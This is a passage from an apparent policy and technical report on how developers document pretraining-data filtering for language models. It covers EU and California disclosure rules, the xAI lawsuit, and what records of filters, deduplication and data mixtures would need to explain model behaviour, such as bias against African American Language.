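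The formats are voluntary, and many developers don't use them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study that found model cards for only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

### What technical reports leave out

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and training corpora and found eight ways of keeping harmful text out of a corpus. Developers of early models such as BERT simply used sources they trusted. Others picked web pages by Reddit votes, or applied quality classifiers, toxicity classifiers, word lists or blocklists of web addresses. Some involved people directly. BLOOM's developers, for example, held events where researchers listed websites to include. In the last category, "safety policy", developers mostly state that they followed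 their own rules.

The survey found no description of any such filter for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Two of the ten, Alpaca and Zephyr, are fine-tuned versions of existing models, so their developers had no pretraining filter to describe. The other developers may well have filtered their data, but readers can't tell from the reports.

Few developers released the scripts they used. C4 is an exception. Its developers published versions with and without its blocklist filter, so later researchers could measure what the filter removed. Recent reports often follow a documentation template but contain only general statements. The report on Google's Gemma mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content". Stranisci and Hardmeier tested one filter that removed 0.1% of mentions of women and another that removed 33%, and Gemma's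 description would fit both. They also found almost no developers who had checked how their filters treated different groups. The main exception was Dolma's developers, who tested their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English.

The survey covers reports up to about the end of 2024. More recently, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average score fell to 40, with IBM scoring highest and xAI and Midjourney lowest. Part of the fall may be due to stricter criteria, since the team raised the standard for several indicators that year, according to the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The total score is also an imprecise measure of openness about curation because it covers many other subjects. The models assessed, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's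 Claude 4, are no longer the companies' latest.

### What open projects publish

Open projects differ in which parts of their curation they publish. FineWeb's developers released their code, thresholds and educational classifier along with the corpus. Because FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu are both public, anyone can compare them to find the text that the educational classifier rejected. Recovering the text that earlier filters rejected is harder, because it requires rerunning the published code on Common Crawl.

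RedPajama v2 is the most useful source for studying rejected text because it includes unfiltered snapshots. But it is a corpus for others to filter, so it doesn't record the choices behind any particular model. *Olmo 3* records those choices in its filter log and mixture weights, and anyone can search the Allen Institute's training data with a public tool. However, the log gives only counts of the rejected pages.

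Such projects are unusual, even among those called open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, the organisation that maintains the standard definition of open source. Most "open" models are open only in that anyone can download their parameters. Mozilla contrasts these models with one from a Swiss public consortium, which released the parameters, data and training code.

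### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, a category that includes large language models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. Open-source models are not exempt. The form of the summary comes from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Providers must fill in three sections:

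- **General information** covers the model, the languages in its training data and the amount of data. For text, the provider chooses one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion.
- **Data sources** covers public datasets, private datasets, pages the provider collected itself, user data and synthetic data.
- **Data processing** covers two subjects: how the provider respected copyright holders' refusals to let others mine their work, and how it removed illegal content.

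Providers report the size of the corpus after processing, so a reader can't calculate what share of the original text was kept. The middle size range is also so wide that a provider would tick the same box before and after a filter cut the corpus from 9 trillion tokens to 900 billion.

The third section leaves out almost all quality filtering. It covers blocklists, keywords and classifiers only as measures against illegal material such as terrorist content, and the Commission expressly excludes data selection meant to make a model more capable. Filters for offensive but legal text also seem to fall outside it. One field elsewhere requires a provider that used only part of a large public dataset to give the "general approach" to choosing that part. A phrase such as "we selected high-quality English pages" might be enough.

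The Commission says explicitly that providers need not disclose mixture weights either. They must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, measured by size after processing, regardless of how often the model trained on it. A 4-billion-token encyclopedia next to a 10-trillion-token web corpus makes up only 0.04% of the text, so the provider could leave it unnamed even after training on it many times.

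Providers that run their own crawlers must list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of text collected. Smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A newspaper can check whether it is on the list, but a high position doesn't show how much of its text remained after filtering. Providers that rely on Common Crawl report it as a public dataset and don't need to list its domains.

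The rules require more disclosure about synthetic text. A provider has to name any model on the market that generated training data, which could help researchers investigate traits that pass between models without being visible in the text. This duty doesn't cover AI models that clean or label data, so a developer that has a language model rate pages for educational value, as FineWeb's developers did, doesn't have to mention it in the summary.

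### The first summaries and enforcement

Blankvoort and colleagues searched for published summaries in January 2026 and found four, along with a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The duty to publish a summary already applied to new models, but the Commission couldn't yet enforce it, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

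They scored each document on up to 242 points, which they combined into grades for transparency and usefulness.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B (SpeakLeash) | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft did not label the Phi-4 document as a summary under the AI Act, so the document's low score may not reflect an attempt to comply. For the template's question about data collected from the web, the document states that Microsoft follows the law on personal information.

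These scores measure how well a provider completed the template. Apertus, Bria and SmolLM3 scored between 92% and 100% on data processing, but that section covers only copyright refusals and illegal content. A provider could score just as well without mentioning a quality classifier. Bria's scores were also high partly because it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires few details.

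The grace period ended on 2 August 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The Commission can now evaluate models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a missing or inadequate summary. Its AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether a particular work was in the training data.

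### California's law

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence systems. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* reproduces the amended text, which lists 12 topics that developers must cover on their websites. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, any copyrighted or personal material, the dates of collection and the use of synthetic data.

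The ninth topic is whether the developer did any "cleaning, processing, or other modification" and for what purpose. This is broader than the EU's section on processing, because it covers quality filters and deduplication as well as the removal of illegal content. But developers need only disclose whether they modified the data and why, so they can keep the method, the threshold and the amount removed private.

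Developers have responded in general terms. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI's disclosure also names only broad categories. The statute sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its unfair competition law.

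### What a reader could learn about a filter

The table compares the two sets of requirements with the main steps of curation.

| Step | EU summary | California summary |
|---|---|---|
| Quality filtering | General approach to selecting part of a large public dataset | Whether the developer processed the data, and why |
| Toxicity filtering | General description of measures against illegal content | Same |
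| Deduplication | No field | Same |
| Mixture weights | No field, only the total size in a broad range | No field, only the number of data points, which can be a range |

Suppose a developer trains its own classifier on school textbooks, applies it to Common Crawl and discards nine-tenths of the pages. Its EU summary could name Common Crawl and state that pages were selected for quality. Its Californian summary could add that the data was cleaned to improve the model's performance. Both would probably comply, and both would read the same if the classifier had favoured Reddit explanations or Wikipedia instead. A reader who noticed that the model did poorly on African American Language or questions about sport could not tell from either summary whether the filter might be responsible.

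If the developer had downloaded FineWeb-Edu instead, the EU summary would have to name and link to it, provided the dataset was large enough. Readers could then look up the rating prompt and threshold, and compare the corpus with unfiltered FineWeb text. The EU rules therefore reveal more about curation that someone else has already documented than about a developer's private filters.

Readers would learn more from a retention rate for each language or dialect. Neither law requires developers to publish these rates, though they could do so without releasing the classifier.

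### Trade secrets

The EU's template lets developers keep the details of their data curation secret. The Commission writes that it weighed the public's interest against trade secrets, and that the result protects "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". The template also requires less detail about licensed data, on the grounds that the rights holders already know about the deal.

In the United States, xAI sued California in December 2025 over the state's training data law. The company argues that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It says the law takes its property, forces it to speak and is too vague. It also argues that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect.

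In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, ruling that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). Popular AI reports that an appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues, so a decision would not settle the main constitutional questions.

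California replies that the summaries contain ordinary facts about a product, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. This is a good answer to the claim that the present law destroys trade secrets, because OpenAI's and xAI's own summaries contain so little. It would be a weaker defence of a law that required more detail. Changing only the reference set of a quality classifier moved one benchmark average by 6 points, so a company that has found a better set has reason to keep it secret. At the hearing, one of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

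The state also argues that the summaries help people judge where a system's biases might come from, but this is doubtful for bias that comes from curation. C4 and the version without its blocklist both come from Common Crawl, but the blocklist removed a far larger share of documents in African American Language than of documents in general.

Supporters of the law make broader arguments. The Knight First Amendment Institute, in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, objects to letting companies decide what the public learns about their products. The Center for AI and Digital Policy argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that removing dangerous text may be the best safeguard against help with biological or chemical weapons, and that without disclosure nobody outside a company can tell whether it has done this. That is a strong reason to disclose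 filters, but AB 2013 would only partly meet it, because a company could truthfully report that it had removed data for safety reasons even if its filter had missed most of the dangerous material. Testing the model's knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues did, would be better evidence that the filter had worked.

Confidential disclosure to a regulator would avoid some of the conflict. The AI Act already requires many providers to keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request. Under Annex XI, this documentation covers curation methods such as cleaning and filtering, so the office could learn details about a filter that the public summary leaves out. Independent researchers and the people whose writing a filter removes have no right to see the documentation.

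## What would a record need to contain to explain later behaviour?

A developer's record of its data curation can meet one of three standards. It can let other people describe the corpus, rebuild it, or test what would have happened under a different choice. The table uses a blocklist as an example.

| Standard | What the developer has to supply | What an outsider can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Describe | Names of the sources and steps, and total sizes | Whether the developer used a blocklist |
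| Rebuild | Exact inputs, code and settings | Which pages the blocklist removed |
| Test | All of the above, plus the training recipe and data order, or finished models that differ only in the blocklist | Whether removing those pages changed the model |

Even a good description of a training corpus can omit details needed to rebuild it. In *RedPajama*, Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to rebuild the training corpus of LLaMA, a 2023 model from Meta. Meta's report had about one paragraph on each of the seven sources. It mentioned five Common Crawl snapshots and a quality classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites, but not which snapshots, how Meta had built the classifier or what cut-off it used. The team picked five snapshots, trained their own classifier and chose a cut-off that left about as many tokens as LLaMA's corpus had. Two classifiers can keep the same number of tokens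 but different pages, so a match in size is weak evidence of a match in content.

Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.1 points below LLaMA on a broad set of benchmarks. They suspect that differences in the corpus contributed. But they also trained on older processors, which required a lower learning rate and a number format with a narrower range, so it is unclear how much the missing details mattered.

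Publishing a pipeline's code isn't enough to make its output easy to reproduce or check. C4's developers released their scripts, but Dodge and colleagues, who documented the corpus in 2021, point out that running them costs thousands of dollars. Anyone who reruns a pipeline also needs to check the result. *CCFinance* (2026), a project that reconstructs samples of financial news, identifies the exact version of its source and the 14.8 million documents it selected. Confirming that a new selection matches still requires a row-by-row comparison of document IDs and text. Publishing a hash of each document would make this easier.

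*Hubble* meets the testing standard for the texts that Wei and colleagues inserted, because they published those texts, the number of copies of each, and matching models trained with and without them.

### Filters

For each filter, the record should contain:

- the version of the code and all settings, including the threshold
- for a classifier, its trained weights and the documents in its reference set
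- the score of every document, including rejected ones
- a random sample of the rejected text
- retention rates by dialect, topic, region and source.

If the record includes each document's scores, anyone can change the threshold and see which documents would be newly kept or removed. The best existing example is RedPajama v2, which has 113 billion lightly filtered documents and 46 quality signals, including the measurements behind the C4 and Gopher rules, counts of blocklisted words and the scores of several classifiers.

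However, the signals cover only the 33 billion documents that a language model trained on Wikipedia predicted best. The other 80 billion, whose language is least like Wikipedia's, come only as text. They probably include much of the dialect writing, so a researcher studying dialects would have to calculate the missing signals.

Keeping scores takes little storage. A 16-byte ID and ten 4-byte scores take up 56 bytes per document, or about 6 terabytes for all of RedPajama v2, compared with 270 terabytes for the corpus itself.

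Pipelines usually stop checking a document once one filter rejects it, so a slow classifier never scores the pages that a blocklist has already removed. The developer then can't tell how many of those pages the other filters would have kept. Running every filter on a random sample of the unfiltered text would give an estimate, with much less compute than running them all on every document.

A modest sample of rejected text can also show much of what a filter removes. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the roughly 30 million documents that C4's blocklist had removed, and found that only 31% were in mainly sexual groups. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. A sample of that size would include about 550 documents labelled as African American Language (AAL), enough to estimate the blocklist's removal rate for documents with that label to within about two percentage points.

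Sampling works badly for very small groups. Sampling one document in 300 would probably capture only one or two from a group of 500. Developers could keep all the rejected text from such groups and record each document's chance of selection, so that others can correct for the uneven sampling. They also need enough independent draws for a precise estimate. *CCFinance* estimated the number of matching articles in a news corpus from only four draws, and its 95% interval ran from 2.15 million to 18.67 million.

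Keeping all the text that a single filter rejects can be practical. Dodge and colleagues host three versions of C4. The final corpus takes up 305 gigabytes when compressed, and the version without the blocklist takes up 380, so keeping the text that the blocklist rejected took only 75 gigabytes more. The version with only the English filter takes up 2.3 terabytes.

### Labels for groups of people

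Calculating retention rates by group requires labels, which can be sensitive or wrong. A file that tagged millions of pages with their authors' likely race could help someone profile those authors. Lucy and colleagues left race and gender out of their study of websites because "about" pages state them less often, which increases the risk of error. They did label countries, assigning one to 63% of sites, while country-code web addresses would have covered only 10%. In a manual check, 91% of the labels were correct.

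Developers can reduce the risk by labelling a text's language rather than its author. Each label should come with its source and a confidence level, as in the regional labels from Al Ghussin and colleagues. They warn against treating those labels as the author's location. Developers can also publish only the rates and delete the labels for individual documents, but then nobody can correct the rates if a better classifier appears.

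The record should also include the code used to label documents. Dodge and colleagues found that C4's blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American Language (AAL). Deas and colleagues used the same dialect classifier and apparently the same rule for assigning labels, but their counts give 37%. Without both sets of code, it is hard to find out why the figures differ.

Some labels are too subjective for a single retention rate. Deas and colleagues measured agreement between their three native speakers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.75 on whether a text had features of AAL but −0.02 on whether it reinforced stereotypes. A developer could reasonably publish a retention rate for AAL, but a rate for "stereotyping text" would depend on who labelled it.

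### Rejected text that developers can't publish

Rejected text can contain private details, copyrighted work or instructions for causing harm. Developers have several alternatives to publishing all of it.

| Alternative | What it still allows | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a random sample | Reading examples and estimating retention rates | Most rare material, and the sample may still contain private or copyrighted text |
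| Publish hashes | Checking whether a filter removed a page that someone already has | Any way to read the text, and matches for pages with even one changed character |
| Give only auditors access | Reading and testing the full text | Checks by everyone else |
| Publish aggregate tables | Comparing retention rates between groups | Answers to questions the tables weren't designed for |

For private or copyrighted web pages, the developer could publish each page's location in Common Crawl. Researchers could then retrieve the text without the developer redistributing it, as long as the archive still holds the page. Material can become unavailable, as happened when Weber and colleagues removed Books3, a collection of pirated books, from their reconstruction of LLaMA's corpus for copyright reasons. Researchers can no longer download the original version from them.

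Even a list of where dangerous text appears is risky, because people could use it to find the text. A classifier trained to detect such text could produce a similar list by ranking pages. Letting only auditors access these filters is the safest way to examine them, but the auditors need the right expertise. For example, biologists may be able to judge whether a filter removed harmless science, but judging its effect on a dialect requires people who speak it.

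Aggregate tables protect privacy only if the developer hides very small groups, since a row with three documents might identify their author. Hiding these rows leaves out some of the groups that filters are most likely to eliminate. Tables also limit readers to the breakdowns the developer chose in advance. For example, a table might give a retention rate for AAL but none for other informal English to compare it with.

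Cryptography can help show which data a developer used in fine-tuning when that data must stay secret. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes proofs of which batches were used. These proofs tie a model to a dataset, but they don't show what a filter removed before the dataset existed.

### Duplicates and mixtures

For deduplication, the record needs to state what counted as a duplicate, which documents were compared with each other, how many copies there were originally and how many were kept. *Olmo 3* documents the first two well. Its developers first removed exact copies, which eliminated 66% of documents and left 12.7 billion. They then split these into 32 parts and searched each part separately for near copies, with a target similarity of 0.80. Removing the near copies left 9.8 billion documents, and removing repeated passages left 9.7 billion.

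The scope of deduplication matters as much as the similarity setting. If the developers assigned documents to the 32 parts at random, any two near copies had only a 1 in 32 chance of being in the same part. A page with 100 near copies would have ended up in about 31 of the parts. Even if the program caught every match within each part, about 31 copies would remain, while a reader who knew only the similarity setting would expect one.

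Recording how many copies each document originally had lets others undo some of the effects of deduplication. *FineWeb2* stores this count with each document it keeps, so later users can give widely copied pages more weight. The software for *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, can keep every copy and label it with the number and size of its duplicate group, so others can also test different rules for choosing which copy to keep.

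The *FineWeb2* release also includes the deduplicated text from before filtering. The corpus's download page on Hugging Face, *fineweb-2*, has a separate folder labelled "removed" for at least one language. With both the filtered and unfiltered text, researchers can study what the filters rejected without processing Common Crawl again.

For mixtures, the record needs the weights at each stage of training, the number of epochs for each source and the order of the documents. The order matters because a model may forget text that appears only early on. A complete list of document IDs for one pass over 10 billion documents takes up only 80 gigabytes, at 8 bytes per ID. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of data provenance, suggests logging datasets, epochs and intermediate results during training.

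### The alternatives a developer tried

For every operation, the record should also include the options the developer tested and the results used to choose between them. Weber and colleagues trained small models on 14 versions of RedPajama v2. Removing near copies and applying the Gopher rules gave the highest benchmark average, 37.6, compared with 36.4 for unfiltered text. But perplexity on Paloma, a varied collection of test text, worsened from 31.1 to 34.5, which a record of only the winning benchmark score would not show.

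Readers also need the losing results to judge how impressive the winning one is. Suppose 14 filters are equally good and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs. The best of the 14 will score about 0.85 points above the true average by luck.

A record is more useful if it includes what the developer didn't try. *FineWeb2* trained 207 models to compare ways of setting filter thresholds in nine languages, but skipped any combination that removed more than 75% of the text. Its results therefore can't show whether a much stricter filter would have worked better.

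Test results don't always explain a decision, because a developer may keep a blocklist for legal or reputational reasons even if it lowers scores. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a log that records approvals, exceptions and reasons alongside technical events. Entries are dated, and the design makes later tampering detectable. Their minimum list for pretraining includes the sources and licences, the filtering and deduplication policies, the resulting dataset versions and the training settings, but not rejected text or retention rates.

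### Machine-readable formats

Standard formats can already store much of this information. The best-known is Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets have Croissant descriptions and that Common Crawl has adopted the latest version, 1.1. Version 1.1 can record which earlier data a file came from, what process produced it, and which person or program was responsible. The *Croissant Format Specification* (MLCommons, 2026) allows these details to be recorded for a whole dataset, a file, a field or a single value.

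A developer could use Croissant to publish a corpus, its document scores and a sample of rejected text as linked files. But Croissant doesn't require provenance, and one example in its specification describes a processing step only as "Corruption Transformation". A developer could describe a filter just as briefly and still follow the format. *SetGo* (2026) notes that Croissant doesn't identify missing information. *CroissantMiner* (2026) reports that details such as a dataset's collection method and known biases exist only in the papers that introduced it.

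Other tools cover different parts of the problem. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) describes a system that traces each output record back to its inputs while developers are still building the pipeline. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, adapt a format for listing software components. Their version identifies the model by its hash and refers to the training data by describing its source and access conditions, which suits data that must stay in a secure environment. They tested it on a model that predicts cancer outcomes, a far smaller task than documenting a web corpus.

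### A model that misreads a dialect

In AAL, "he be working" describes a habit. Suppose users report that a model takes it to mean that he is working now. A developer with a full record could check four possible causes.

| Possible cause | What the developer would find |
|---|---|
| The sources contained little AAL | Few AAL documents in a random sample of the text before filtering |
| A filter removed it | A much lower retention rate for AAL than for other text at that filter |
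| The mixture gave it a low weight | AAL documents in the final corpus, but mostly from a source that the model trained on for a small fraction of an epoch |
| Post-training changed the model | Correct interpretation at the end of pretraining, but not in the finished model |

The developer can test how the pretrained model interprets the phrase by comparing the probabilities it gives to continuations such as "every weekend" and "right now". Asking the model what the phrase means would be a poor test, because it may not follow instructions.

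Several causes may contribute to a model's later behaviour, and retention rates help compare them. In this example, the blocklist rates are for C4 and the others are invented.

| Filter | AAL documents kept | All documents kept | AAL's share multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language identification | 90% | 95% | 0.95 |
| Blocklist | 63% | 92% | 0.68 |
| Quality classifier | 2% | 10% | 0.20 |

If AAL made up 0.2% of documents at the start, it would make up about 0.026% after all three filters. The blocklist cut its share by about a third and the quality classifier cut it by four-fifths, so the classifier is probably the main cause.

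The developer should then have speakers of AAL check the labels on documents entering the classifier and on those it kept. Suppose they find that 45% of the documents labelled AAL were correctly labelled before filtering, and 80% after. If we ignore any AAL that the labels missed, the classifier kept 2% × 80/45, or about 3.6%, of the real AAL. Part of the apparent loss was therefore mislabelled text, such as lists of song titles.

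Even a very low retention rate doesn't prove that the classifier caused the misreading. To test this, the developer could train small models on three corpora of equal size:

- **Current corpus:** the text as filtered.
- **Restored AAL:** the same, with some ordinary web text replaced by AAL that the classifier had rejected.
- **Restored informal text:** the same, with an equal amount of rejected informal writing in other varieties of English.

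If restoring the AAL text improves the model's reading of the phrase and restoring the other text does not, the missing dialect text is the likely cause. If both help equally, the problem is probably a lack of informal writing. The experiment takes 12 small training runs, four for each corpus.

If neither helps, the models may be too small to learn the distinction. The developer can test whether they distinguish "he works" from "he is working" in mainstream English. If they can't, the experiment needs larger models. It may also need more restored text, since a model can learn almost nothing from a source below a certain weight in the mixture.

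The other causes call for different experiments. To test whether a low weight is the cause, the developer would keep the same documents and increase their share. If the sources contained little AAL, changing the filters wouldn't help, and the developer would have to add new text, such as interview transcripts. To test post-training, they could start from the same pretrained model and change only the later training data.

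### What still requires more training

No record of the data can replace training models with and without a filter. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), the report on a very small language model, says that 2.96 million of 9.65 million candidate documents were kept and gives the main reasons for rejecting the rest. But the model's developers don't credit any filter with improving it, because they didn't train a version without that filter.

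Training more models is also the only way to learn how two choices interact, whether an effect found in a small model holds in a large one, and how much a result varies by chance. A released pair of models settles only the question it was built to test. *Hubble*'s models, for example, show the effect of inserted copies but not of a different quality classifier.

If developers save models from several points in training, later experiments can use less compute by restarting from a saved model with changed data instead of training from the beginning. However, a change made late in training may have a different effect from the same change made throughout, as it did for memorization in *Hubble*.
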